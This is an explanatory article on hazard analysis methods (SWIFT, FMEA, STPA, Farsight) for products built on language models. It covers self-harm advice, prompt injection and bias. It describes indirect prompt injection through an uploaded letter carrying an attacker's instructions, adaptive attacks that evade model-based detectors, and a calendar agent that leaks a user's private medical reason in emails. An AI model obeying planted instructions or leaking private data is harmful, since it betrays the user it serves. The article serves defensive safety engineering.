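# What-if analysis for products built on language models: self-harm advice, prompt injection and gender discrimination

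## What-if analysis and the parts of a language-model product

What-if analysis is a method for finding out how a system could fail before it does. People who know the system meet and ask questions such as "What if the pump stops?" or "What if the operator opens the wrong valve?" For each question, they work out what would follow, which safeguards exist and whether those are enough. Chemical plants have used the method for decades, and hospitals later adopted a version of it. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and writes a reply to the text it receives. A team building a product on an LLM can ask what-if questions before release. What if the product gives advice that leads a user to self-harm? What if it follows instructions that an attacker has planted? What if it treats women worse than men?

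In safety engineering, a loss is an outcome that someone affected by the system would want to avoid, such as an injury or unfair treatment. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss. A control is any measure, technical or human, that prevents a hazard or limits its harm. When one ship pumps fuel to another, a ruptured hose is a hazard, a sailor getting burned is a loss, and a valve that shuts off the flow is a control.

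### From chemical plants to SWIFT

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires companies that handle dangerous chemicals above set quantities to analyse the hazards of their processes. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002) lists six acceptable methods, starting with what-if analysis. With any method, the analysis must cover earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, human factors, and what happens when controls fail. The team must include an employee with experience of the process and someone who knows the method. The company must document how it resolved each recommendation and update the analysis at least every five years.

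What-if analysis is one of the less demanding methods on the list. OSHA's *Process Safety Management for Small Businesses* (2017) suggests a combined what-if and checklist review for simple processes and more demanding methods, such as the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), for complex ones. In a HAZOP, a team goes through a design section by section and applies fixed guide words like "no", "more" and "reverse" to each quantity, which gives cases such as no flow, more pressure and reverse flow.

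The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) falls between an open brainstorm and a HAZOP. Like HAZOP, it began in the chemical industry, as a quicker alternative where a HAZOP does not fit. The UK Ministry of Defence's *SWIFT*, a guide for defence projects, recommends a group of four to eight, including a leader and a recorder. The group first agrees on what the system is meant to do and where its boundaries are. The leader then names a category of problem, such as operating errors, equipment malfunction or emergency operations, and the group raises as many questions as it can before answering any, because stopping to answer makes people forget the next question. The leader also has a checklist of prompts, drawn partly from accident reports, but uses it only when the group runs out of ideas. The group then takes the questions one at a time and fills in a log sheet with four columns: what if,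 consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations.

The fuel hose comes from the Ministry's worked example. If the hose ruptures, fuel spills onto one of the ships, which could cause fire and pollution. The existing safeguards are a visual inspection before use, a test every six months, and an operator who can stop the pump and close valves by hand. The recommendation is to fit actuated valves on both ships so that the crew can cut off the supply quickly.

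SWIFT's weakness is that it depends on the participants. The Ministry warns that if nobody asks the important question, the analysis will probably miss the problem, and a later reviewer will struggle to spot the gap because there is no formal structure to audit against. Most what-if reviews also produce no numbers. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP, 2020) notes that the traditional method has no risk assessment step and refers readers to an international standard, ISO 31010:2019, which suggests that teams write down each risk with its causes, consequences and expected controls.

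### FMEA and the evidence from healthcare

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is the better-known method in hospitals. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, 48 of which used FMEA. The method works from the bottom up. The team draws a flowchart of the process and lists the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects. It then scores each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually on ten-point scales, and multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, which it uses to decide which failures to address first.

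That number looks more exact than it is. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the scores are only rankings: a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2, but nobody has shown it to be twice as bad, so multiplying the scores means little. For example, a failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability comes to 192, and so does one scored 8, 3 and 8. Adding one point of severity raises the first to 256 but the second only to 216.

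FMEA is also slow. *Beyond FMEA* (Card, Ward and Clarkson, 2012) presented SWIFT to healthcare as a flexible, high-level alternative. In an interview for *A new way to figure out what went wrong* (2012), Card said there were "no indications" that the extra time FMEA takes led to better results.

Two years later, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) provided some evidence on this point in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*. They ran two workshops on the same day, one using SWIFT and the other using the healthcare version of FMEA. Both examined a London service in which pharmacists manage patients on the anticoagulant warfarin. Each workshop had five participants, with professions matched between the two groups, and both used the same breakdown of the clinic's tasks.

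| | SWIFT | Healthcare FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Of these, the other method also found | 17 | 16 |
| The other method found in part | 11 | 14 |
| The other method missed | 33 | 42 |

FMEA took three times as many hours as SWIFT and found only 18% more risks, which seems to favour SWIFT. But of the 12 gravest risks, those the FMEA group marked as both red and worth pursuing, the SWIFT group fully matched none and partially matched five. It completely missed the risk of staff documenting an incorrect dose. Potts and colleagues also used the overlap to estimate, with a method biologists use to count animals, that about 190 risks might exist. If so, the two workshops together found fewer than 60% of them. The exact figures deserve little weight, because they come from ten people who had never used either method,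 in sessions whose length the researchers had fixed in advance. The poor overlap is harder to dismiss, since other researchers had already found that two groups using FMEA on the same process produced different lists.

Both workshops also missed issues the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other health services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem. It barely came up because the task breakdown covered only the clinic's own work. Patients' understanding of their treatment came up in the FMEA workshop, but the group set it aside because it did not fit the structure, and it never reached the final list.

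Shebl and colleagues found a similar gap at two English hospitals, where FMEA teams had studied the use of two antibiotics. Of 22 relevant incidents in the hospitals' reporting database, nine were of types the teams had not listed. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the most common failure in the database. Both groups of researchers advise against relying on a single method, and Potts and colleagues recommend combining several with records of past incidents. Builders of a new kind of product have fewer such records. They also change their products often, and OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* cautions that a checklist can miss the most recent changes.

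### The parts of a product and the places for a control

An LLM-based product is software that has a language model as one of several parts. For example, a debt-advice charity might put a chat assistant on its website. A visitor types a question into the interface, which here is a chat window. The software combines the question with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, which the visitor usually does not see. It also searches the charity's guidance pages and adds the passages that seem relevant. The model writes a reply based on all this text. It may also be able to use tools, for example to book an appointment with an adviser. A language model that can act through tools is called an agent. Filters check text on its way in or out, and human advisers take over when a case is too hard for the assistant.

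The charity can put a control at any of these points.

| Part | Example of a control |
|---|---|
| Model | Choosing one whose developer trained it to refuse harmful requests |
| System prompt | Instructions on what to leave to a human adviser |
| Retrieved documents | A list of approved sources |
| Tools | Narrow permissions, and a check on each action before it runs |
| Filters | Screening of the visitor's message and of the reply |
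| Interface | A button that reaches an adviser |
| Human staff | Approval of risky actions, and regular reading of conversations |

Microsoft's *Infuse responsible AI tools and practices in your LLMOps* groups the technical measures into four layers: the model, the safety system around it, the system prompt and the material that grounds the replies, and the user experience. The model and the safety system usually come with the platform and are much the same across many products. The builder, who knows what the product is for, is largely responsible for the system prompt, the documents and the interface. In its guidance on measuring harms, Microsoft tells builders to add metrics for harms they did not anticipate at first, which fits the hospital evidence that a first list is never complete.

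A guardrail is an automated control that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. Some guardrails apply fixed rules, and others are models themselves. The filter described in Microsoft's *How Azure AI Content Safety helps protect users* uses models to detect hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and gives each suspect text an estimated severity score. The business that uses the filter decides what to block and what to flag. *A Reference Architecture for Designing Foundation Model based Systems* (2023) places guardrails at three stages: before the model receives the user's message, while the product fetches documents or calls tools during the task, and after the model replies.

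The middle stage matters most for agents because a harmless-looking reply can accompany a harmful action. In one design, from *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), software intercepts every tool call that the agent proposes, and a guardrail passes it, blocks it or sends back a correction before anything runs. Checks on actions can give stronger guarantees than checks on wording, according to *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026), but someone has to specify by hand exactly what the agent may do, which gets harder as the agent's work becomes more open-ended.

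Guardrails sometimes block harmless text and let harmful text through, so builders need to know how their controls fail as well as where they are in the product. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that works back from losses to controls, includes a formal step for examining how controls fail. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make the running product fail in order to find its weaknesses. It can show which of the problems suspected in a what-if session are real.

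### Three kinds of failure

Self-harm advice involves a vulnerable user, and nobody is attacking the product. The reply might suit most people who could have asked the same question, but it harms this user because of who they are and their state of mind, and the developer may know nothing about either. A group of healthy engineers will have trouble thinking of such cases, because a SWIFT group misses problems its members have never encountered. However, a qualified reader can usually recognize the failure from a single conversation.

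Prompt injection is any text, from a user or in material the product reads, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants it in something the product will read later, such as a web page, an email or a document, and the user may be the victim. For example, if a visitor uploads a letter from a fraudulent lender to the debt assistant, the letter could carry instructions meant for the model. The hose on the tanker ruptures by chance, and testing it every six months makes that less likely, but an attacker can study a test and look for ways around it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) reports that attacks adapted to a defence often get past detectors that are themselves models, while rule-based detectors take a lot of human effort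 and generalise poorly. A defence's past success rate is therefore a less reliable guide to its future performance than a mechanical part's would be.

Gender discrimination often becomes visible only when many ordinary outputs are compared. Suppose the debt assistant tends to tell men to negotiate with their lenders and women to cut their household spending. Each reply could be polite, accurate and useful, so a guardrail that checks one reply at a time would not block any of them. Reading conversations one by one would not help much either. The charity would need to run a paired test, in which it gives the assistant two inputs that differ only in one trait, such as the visitor's gender, and compares the outputs. It would need enough pairs to tell a pattern from chance.

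### One question, step by step

Suppose the charity's team asks: what if a visitor writes that they no longer want to live?

The cause is that some people who look for debt advice are desperate, and the charity's system prompt tells the model to discuss only money. The possible consequences are that the assistant answers with a repayment plan, or that a filter recognises the message as self-harm content and blocks it, so the visitor sees an error notice. Either way, a person in danger has asked for help and received none, and could die.

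The next step is to consider the existing controls. The model's training may lead it to respond with care and suggest a helpline, though the instruction to stay on the subject of debt makes this less likely. The filter may well detect the message, but the charity has set it to block, which protects the charity from an embarrassing reply without helping the visitor.

Another control would change what happens after detection. The interface could show a crisis line number and pass the conversation to an adviser, and the system prompt could make an exception for any sign of danger. The team records this as a recommendation and then has to ask what happens when no adviser is on duty, such as at three in the morning.

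## Two published hazard analyses: a code-writing model and a trail-finding assistant

The debt charity is an invented example. An early published analysis of a real product concerns Codex, a language model that OpenAI trained further on public code to write programs. Programmers could use it through GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as they type, or through an API, which lets other software send requests to the model. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) described how OpenAI looked for the harm such a model could do.

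### How OpenAI rated the hazards of Codex

Hazard analysts normally know roughly what a machine can do and how it fails, but nobody knew this about Codex, so the team tested it first. Codex handled two or three related variables in a program but did poorly with four or more. It also did poorly at code that has to do several things at once, and it could not turn a general description of an aircraft system into working software. The team used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was.

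It also defined four losses.

| Loss | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct harm | Physical or psychological injury, damage to property or the environment, denial of important services | Encouraging suicide in a therapy setting |
| Incitement, manipulation or radicalisation | Output that is a significant cause of someone harming themselves or others | Affirming a patient's violent behaviour |
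| Discriminatory harm | Output that helps to keep up systemic harm against a group | Hidden bias in judging loan or job applicants |
| Consequential error | False beliefs that lead people or institutions into damaging decisions | A tool that claims to detect criminality from someone's appearance |

The team meant the list to cover all language models, which explains why two of the examples come from therapy, an unlikely use for a code-writing model. By 2022, OpenAI had recorded that a model might encourage suicide or quietly discriminate against job applicants. But the paper gives full ratings for only three sample hazards, and none of them leads to the suicide example.

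The team ranked hazards using a scheme adapted from safety engineering. Each hazard has a severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and a probability from A (frequent) to E (improbable), and the pair determines what management must do. A hazard rated 2B is unacceptable, and operations must stop until someone fixes it. A hazard rated 2C is undesirable, and senior managers decide whether to accept it.

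In one of the sample hazards, a programmer uses Codex to write code that sorts people by gender. The generated code allows for only two genders, so the application misgenders people. The team rated this hazard 2B. The team's controls were usage policies, blocking some suggestions, documenting the model's limits and choosing the training data more carefully. With these controls, the team rated the hazard 2C.

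A one-letter difference in the rating therefore decides whether a product must stop or a manager may approve it, and the team had not measured that difference. Khlaaf and colleagues call the effect of controls on the ratings an open question and recommend continued monitoring to check it. The severity scale also fits discrimination poorly, because its definition of "critical" mentions discriminatory harm that may put several people in hospital, which misgendering rarely does. The team justified the rating partly by how unevenly the harm falls on different groups.

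Another sample hazard is that people use Codex to help build weapons systems. The team expected limits on requests and on the structure of the code to lower the severity from catastrophic to major. Such limits seem to make the event rarer rather than less deadly, and both ratings lead to the same decision. Like the risk priority numbers in FMEA, these ratings record judgement and look more reliable than they are.

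The mitigations are more useful because many are specific. For example, Codex should not complete "f" to "female", but it could reasonably do so after "fem". The interface could highlight generated code and add short delays so that programmers read a suggestion before accepting it. Filters could block toxic output and detect users who try to turn the code tool into a general chatbot. Khlaaf and colleagues considered all of these feasible immediately. They listed other measures as long-term work, including further training on small, carefully chosen datasets and a "bias bounty" programme to involve users and workers in finding problems. They did not rank the measures. Builders should reduce the remaining risk as far as is reasonably practicable, weighing the safety gained against the cost.

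### The four steps of STPA

STPA does not use estimates of probability. It is based on a theory of accidents by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who argued that accidents in complex systems often happen even when every component works as designed, because the components interact badly or nobody controls them adequately. An STPA team starts from what people could lose and works back to whoever or whatever should prevent that loss, whereas an FMEA team starts from single steps.

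Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, set out four steps:

1. **Define the purpose.** The team lists the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system affects, and what each of them values. The violation of a value is a loss. The team then looks for hazards that could lead to each loss and turns each hazard into a constraint, a condition that must hold to prevent it.
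2. **Model the control structure.** The team draws a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback comes back. A controller can be a piece of software, a person or an organisation. Every constraint that the team wants to enforce needs at least one.
3. **Find unsafe control actions.** For each action by a controller, the team asks whether a hazard could arise if the action is missing, wrong, badly timed, out of order, too long or cut short.
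4. **Find loss scenarios.** The team asks why a controller might act unsafely, changes the controls accordingly, and goes through the steps again with the new design.

In the debt charity's case, the adviser is a controller and taking over the conversation is a control action. At three in the morning this action is missing because the charity has no night shift, and that lack of staff is the loss scenario.

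### From 20 stakeholders to three hazards

Hong and colleagues based their example on an existing assistant inside ChatGPT that recommends outdoor trails, which they chose because it seems harmless. A user asks for dog-friendly trails near a town, the software fetches trail data from the website AllTrails, and the model writes a reply. As far as the researchers knew, the only controls were the developers' system prompt and ChatGPT's own safeguards.

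GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, drafted the lists, and people decided what to keep. The first list had 20 stakeholders, including hikers, developers, local businesses and the organisations that manage trails. Their values were the basis for 145 losses. For example, a hiker values accurate information, so inaccurate information is a loss. The model drafted 1,159 hazards from these losses in a few minutes, for less than two US dollars. It then helped merge similar hazards, while people supervised how fine the distinctions should be, which left 50.

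One of the 50 is that the assistant could send people into fragile habitats or onto trails in dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated this hazard without the analysis. A park ranger would probably have thought of it quickly, which suggests that the model was partly substituting for people with relevant experience who did not take part.

The researchers next looked for controls that could prevent each hazard, make it rarer, make it less likely to cause a loss, or make the loss less severe. With the model's help, they found 10 to 15 possible controls per hazard. They then continued with three hazards: poor personalisation, the lack of a central place to monitor performance and feedback, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent or see their data. They did not continue with the hazard of dangerous trails, although it is the most likely of the four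 hazards printed in the paper to get someone hurt.

The suggested controls also show why the later steps matter. To improve personalisation, the model generated the suggestion that users connect their social media or fitness accounts. The researchers liked this idea because it seemed easy and effective, but it would also give the assistant much more personal data, which would make the hazard about consent worse.

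### The dashboard that nobody checks

The monitoring hazard is the easiest to follow from start to finish. A new version of the model might start to describe closed trails as open. The developers need to find out before someone relies on the wrong information, so the constraint is that they must be able to see how the assistant is performing. The proposed control was a dashboard that collects data from the model and the trail service and sends automatic alerts about anything unusual.

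In the third step, the researchers examined the data scientists who would act on this information by changing the model version or the prompts. They might upgrade too early, before anyone has analysed the new version, or react too late to a problem. In the fourth step, the researchers gave reasons why this might happen. The data scientists might trust that a newer model is better without checking how it works with the trail service, or they might have too much data and no clear priorities.

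The review also exposed a weakness in the dashboard, and Hong and colleagues call their first approach naive. Nothing ensured that an operator would look at the dashboard regularly, recognise a problem, or keep paying attention after a run of false alarms. They added procedures for setting up alerts and for finding and removing false ones, and they made someone responsible for checking in with the operator every month.

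This is the most persuasive part of the example, because a team with an ordinary what-if log might have written "dashboard" in the safeguards column and moved on. The repair could fail in the same way as the original, since the person responsible for the monthly check-in may also get busy or leave. A month is also a long time for an assistant to send hikers to closed trails. STPA calls for another round of analysis at this point, but the published example ends.

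The hazard is also easy to trace. It is described as the lack of a central dashboard or knowledge repository, so the description already contains the remedy. A hazard such as "the assistant recommends a trail during a storm" would have been a harder test, because a team could respond with a weather feed, a warning, a refusal or a link to the park authority, and would have to work out how each could fail.

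### Could the team have seen it coming?

Hong and colleagues argue that when a company calls a harm an "unintended consequence", this means only that nobody anticipated it, and that many such harms can be anticipated. Their example supports a modest version of this claim. For very little money, a team without safety engineers can produce a broad list of specific hazards for an everyday product, and the last two steps of STPA can reveal weaknesses in a control before anyone builds it.

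The trail assistant's hazard list does not show that the team would have anticipated the failures that matter. Testing that would require comparing the list with what later went wrong, as Shebl and colleagues did when they checked FMEA results against a hospital's incident reports. Nobody has published such a comparison for the trail assistant. The researchers present their work as a position paper with one example, and they did not test any of the proposed controls in use.

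The length of the list is also a problem. Almost any later accident will resemble something on a list of 1,159 hazards, but a team has usefully anticipated a failure only if it picked that failure out and acted on it. Here, 47 of the 50 merged hazards went no further. At 10 to 15 ideas each, the full set would have produced 500 to 750 possible controls, each with its own ways to fail. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis quickly became unmanageable and that some of the harms were minor or far-fetched. They leave the hardest part of the work, judging severity and deciding where to focus, to developers.

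Hong and Kästner later worked with four other researchers to bring a similar analysis closer to working software. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical calendar agent that can list events, change them and send emails. A user books a treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked the product.

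The first step of STPA identifies two competing losses, because the user values privacy and colleagues value prompt notice of changes. The researchers turned both into precise rules. An email must leave out anything that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must send one email to each attendee after every change. Software outside the agent would intercept each tool call and block it, allow it, require a further step or ask the user to confirm.

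They checked the rules with Alloy, a program that searches every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data, but with them it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. This is stronger evidence than the trail example offers, but the check covered a formal model of the agent, and the software to enforce the rules was still only planned. The rules also depend on reliable labels showing which data is private, and they cover only the hazards the team thought of.

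### What practitioners made of the methods

In the summer of 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning (*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, 2022). Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and two were engineers. The interviewer explained FMEA using the example of a car tyre and STPA using a new surgical technique, spending about five minutes on each, and then asked participants how they might apply the methods to a system they had assessed.

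The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to work that was often improvised. Many already knew something like FMEA but noticed that it does not lead a team to think systematically about how people interact with a system. They liked that STPA starts with stakeholders and losses. Some doubted that a diagram of controllers and feedback could represent social life accurately, and one researcher said it was hard to get people to write down a model of the entire system.

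Participants also doubted that their companies would adopt the methods. Employers rewarded product teams for launching, and risk work could delay a launch. One product manager said the processes were "so far from where our engineering culture is at". Participants wanted something simple, and they wanted concrete evidence that STPA worked before they invested in it. One lighter alternative is Farsight, a tool that shows builders possible harms as they write a prompt.

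Another concern was how to analyse a system with no defined use, such as a general language model. Doshi and colleagues similarly say that it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do anything. This is less of a problem for a builder whose product has a single use.

These are first impressions from people without training in safety engineering, mostly at large multinational companies. They found the methods appealing, and the interviews revealed possible obstacles to using them, but nobody in the study carried out an analysis.

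*System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* applied STPA to US states' prescription drug monitoring programmes, several of which rely on a machine-learning risk score. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) then used three cases to adapt the method: a warning system for sepsis in premature babies, automated insulin dosing, and image generation for storyboards. They produced PHASE, a step-by-step guide for people with no background in system safety.

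The four steps carried over with few changes. The main addition is a wider definition of losses, which includes privacy, autonomy and diversity as well as injury and poor performance. PHASE also covers how a company works. An unsafe control action can be a poor design decision or a failure of communication, as well as a malfunction such as a pump releasing too little insulin. In several cases, the people who built a model had no way to give feedback to those who had collected its data.

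PHASE makes STPA easier to learn, but applying it still takes expertise and time. Its creators carried out the three analyses themselves and tested an early draft of the guide with four graduate students, so there is little evidence of how well a busy product team could use it. They also warn that a poor analysis can give outsiders false assurance.

### Can the drafting model be trusted?

Using a language model to draft the analysis addresses the complaint about time, but the model can make mistakes. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of ChatGPT for STPA on a car's emergency braking and on a system for managing electricity demand. It found that ChatGPT could be inadequate without human intervention, but might outperform human experts with careful design. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and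 Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents a free tool that automates parts of the method, and reports high accuracy on analyses that engineers and researchers had written.

Results are worse when models work alone. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention? (2026)*, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were semantically valid. The suggested safeguards also leaned heavily towards procedures, leaving out many other ways to reduce risk.

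The largest test comes from the car industry. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models, including GPT-5.5, cases from a set of 3,000 that certified safety engineers had analysed. In every case a car produces drive force that the driver did not ask for, but the road, weather, speed and traffic vary between cases. The models had to describe the hazard and rate its exposure, severity and controllability (how well the people involved could avoid the harm). A fixed table converts those three ratings into a safety level.

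The models were good at naming who was at risk, with most scores above 0.9 out of 1. But they scored at most 0.2 on matching the experts' account of how the malfunction would lead to the hazardous event in that particular situation, and they often left out details that made the situation dangerous. No model chose the right safety level in more than about 53% of cases, whereas two engineers reviewing the same material agreed on about 90% of the annotations.

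The models made one serious error more often when asked to reason step by step. They dismissed 41.0% of the cases that needed a special safety requirement as needing none, up from 14.9%. A fluent explanation is therefore no reason to trust a rating. These results concern one malfunction in cars, and a chat product has different hazards, but they support Hong and colleagues' approach, in which the model suggests and people judge. They are also a reason not to let a model assign ratings like those for Codex.

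Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, addressed the drafting model's errors more directly by applying STPA to the drafting tool itself. Their hazards include the tool citing a safety standard that does not exist, writing a requirement too vague to test, or keeping no record of which model produced which output. From these they derived 29 principles, 21 for what the tool writes and eight for how it operates, and built checks into the software.

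The most important design choice is to have ordinary software, rather than the model, decide which unsafe control actions to consider. Once the model has proposed a control structure, the software creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, action and type of failure. The model must fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. Other checks flag vague wording, overconfidence and unverified standards. If errors remain, the tool will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer records a reason for overriding it.

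To test the 21 writing principles, the researchers wrote 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or skipping a type of failure, and scored the answers from 0 to 2. The principles raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest made almost no difference. A builder could write similar task-specific rules for a what-if session with little effort.

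The choice of model still mattered. With the same instructions, five models from different companies found between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system on average. A longer list is not necessarily better, but a team that uses only one model cannot tell how much it has missed. The tool can compare results from several models and show an engineer where they differ.

Tetteh and colleagues also report that stronger instructions seemed to improve coverage of the tool's own hazards in an earlier experiment, but the effect disappeared when they repeated it under controlled settings. More importantly, no practising safety engineers have independently scored the analyses. The researchers wrote both the principles and the standard for judging the answers, so the tool's improvement shows that it follows their rules better. They describe the tool as an aid to expert review.

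The blank entries guarantee that the model covers every action in the control structure, but they don't restrict how it drafts that structure. If it leaves out the charity's night-time adviser, the software creates no entry for a missing adviser, and an engineer has to notice the gap. Participants in the warfarin workshops overlooked family doctors for the same reason.

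## Farsight: a tool that shows builders possible harms as they write a prompt

The practitioners who gave their first impressions of FMEA and STPA wanted something simple that would not delay a launch. *Farsight* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) presents a much lighter tool, developed at Google Research. It works inside the web page where a builder writes and tests a prompt, the text that tells the model what to do, so the builder doesn't have to arrange a workshop or fill in a separate form.

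### From a prompt to a list of harms

Farsight shows a small warning symbol next to the prompt. Each time the builder runs the prompt, the software compares it with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. It converts the prompt and the reports into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measures how close the embeddings are. The symbol shows how many reports are moderately or remotely relevant, and it becomes more noticeable as the alert level rises.

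Wang and colleagues use this count as a stand-in for risk because there is no settled way to measure a prompt's risk. The stand-in is rough because the count depends on what has already gone wrong and been reported in the news. A prompt for a new kind of product could therefore produce a calm symbol even if the product is risky.

Clicking the symbol opens a sidebar with the headlines of up to 30 related incidents. Below them, an LLM suggests ways people might use the product, each with a possible harm. It sorts the uses into intended uses, high-stakes uses (in medicine, finance or law, for example) and misuse.

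The builder can then open a larger window that shows the suggestions as a tree. The LLM summarises the prompt, and the builder corrects the summary. The LLM then proposes uses, the people each use affects, and the harms to those people. The builder can rewrite, delete or add entries, have the LLM redo everything below an entry, rate the severity of each harm and export the result.

In the paper's invented example, a teacher is building a tool that comments on students' essays. The LLM suggests that students may miss out on personal feedback, which she had not considered. She deletes a suggestion that teachers will lose their jobs and adds her own concern that checking the tool's comments might take longer than marking the essays. She eventually abandons the essay tool.

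This covers roughly the same ground as the first step of STPA. Farsight has no equivalent of the later steps, which deal with controls.

### What ten builders did before they had the tool

While designing Farsight, Wang and colleagues interviewed ten Google employees who write prompts and showed them early versions of the tool. Six had no expertise in responsible AI, the field concerned with AI's harms to people, and none of them usually considered harms while writing prompts. Three of the four with that expertise did. One software engineer avoided compliance tools such as checklists "unless I have to".

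Ten people from one company cannot show how common this is, but their answers explain why Farsight appears without anyone opening it. Their ratings also influenced the design. For helpfulness, they gave the ability to add and edit uses 4.2 out of 5, an animated assistant like Microsoft's old Clippy 2.8, and a feed of the latest incidents, relevant or not, 2.4.

### The evaluation with 42 builders

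The main study had 42 participants, all from Google, half of them software engineers. On average, they rated their knowledge of responsible AI at 2.55 out of 5. Wang and colleagues compared three aids: the full version of Farsight; Farsight Lite, which has the symbol and the sidebar but no tree; and a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for modelling harm with a published list of 20 types of harm.

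Participants first spent up to 10 minutes alone, listing harms that an email summariser could cause. They then had up to 25 minutes to list harms from a classifier that detects toxic text, with the help of one of the three aids. Next, they worked alone again for 10 minutes, on an article summariser. Because the two summarisers are so similar, any difference between the harms listed for each suggests what people had learned from the aid. In a further task, on a maths tutor, 28 of the participants tried a different aid. The combinations of aids made six conditions, with seven people in each.

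| Aid used between the two unaided tasks | Average change in the number of harms | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| Farsight | +2.42 | 1.21 |
| Farsight Lite | +3.00 | 1.27 |
| Written guide | −0.14 | not significant |

Cohen's d divides the average change by how much the changes varied between people, and researchers usually call a value above 0.8 large. Practice alone should have helped all three groups, but the group that used the guide stayed about the same, which suggests that Farsight made a difference. However, the tests compared each group's change with zero, not with the other groups' changes. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the guide tired three people, who then found fewer harms than before.

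The tree, the most elaborate part of Farsight, did not raise this count. Users of Farsight Lite gained slightly more than users of the full version, although Wang and colleagues write that the full version was more effective on all measures. With 14 people using each version, the difference could easily be due to chance.

While using an aid, people listed about four more harms with either version of Farsight than with the guide (d = 1.57 and 1.48). This comparison is less informative because Farsight's users could pick harms that the LLM had already written.

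To check whether the extra harms were worth knowing about, seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms from all the tasks. Three raters scored each harm for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid the participant had used. Average scores did not change significantly after participants used any of the aids, and Wang and colleagues conclude that participants listed more harms of the same quality.

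But the raters barely agreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, they scored the likelihood of a wrong summary damaging a journalist's reputation as 1, 4 and 3 on a four-point scale. With scores this noisy, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

In the first task, most participants started by thinking about the technology and its faults, such as a wrong summary, much as an FMEA team would. After using any of the aids, more of them started with who would use the product and why. The full version of Farsight did the most to make participants consider people who never use the product themselves, and harms that lead to further harms. For example, the LLM suggested that moderators might use the toxicity classifier to find abusive posts and that hate groups might use it to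 recruit. One participant combined these uses and added that moderators could receive death threats. Thinking about users first is useful for anticipating self-harm advice, where the danger depends on who is asking.

Participants rated the incident reports, Farsight's only record of real events, lower than its other features. Some found them irrelevant, and reading them took time.

The study cannot show whether Farsight made any released product safer. Participants assessed features chosen by the researchers, who did not follow any product through to release. They did the second unaided task right after using the aid, so the gain might fade within days. As with the trail assistant's hazards, nobody compared the lists with later failures, so the extra harms may not include the ones that matter.

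The version in the study didn't help builders mitigate harms, which Wang and colleagues regarded as an open research problem. Some participants thought of remedies unprompted, such as letting people appeal when the classifier removes their post. Others found the warnings upsetting, including one who felt anxious about misuse that they could do little to stop. Another warned that people have an "empathy quota" and might use it on the wrong things. The team later added links to safety resources, which appear when a builder exports the list.

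### From harms to mitigations

*Privy* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Farsight's workflow to privacy and adds a step for planning mitigations. The builder describes the product and its uses, chooses the most serious of 12 types of privacy risk, and writes a plan for dealing with them. In this last step, the LLM generates questions instead of solutions, and the builder has to work out the answers. For a tutoring product that monitors students' learning history, one question might be how students could limit or delete that data.

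Lee and colleagues tested Privy with 24 people who build AI products and are not privacy experts. Half used the LLM version, and half used a worksheet with the same steps and fixed questions. Each person assessed one of two invented products, such as an assistant that summarises online meetings, and planned mitigations for three risks. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version each person had used. On their six-point scale, 3 means "slightly disagree" and 4 means "slightly agree".

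| Statement the experts rated | LLM version | Worksheet |
|---|---|---|
| The risk is relevant to the product | 5.09 | 4.06 |
| The risk could have a significant impact | 5.46 | 4.49 |
| The plan is effective against the risk | 4.37 | 3.35 |
| The plan is practical | 4.42 | 3.42 |
| The plan is a good starting point | 4.69 | 3.42 |

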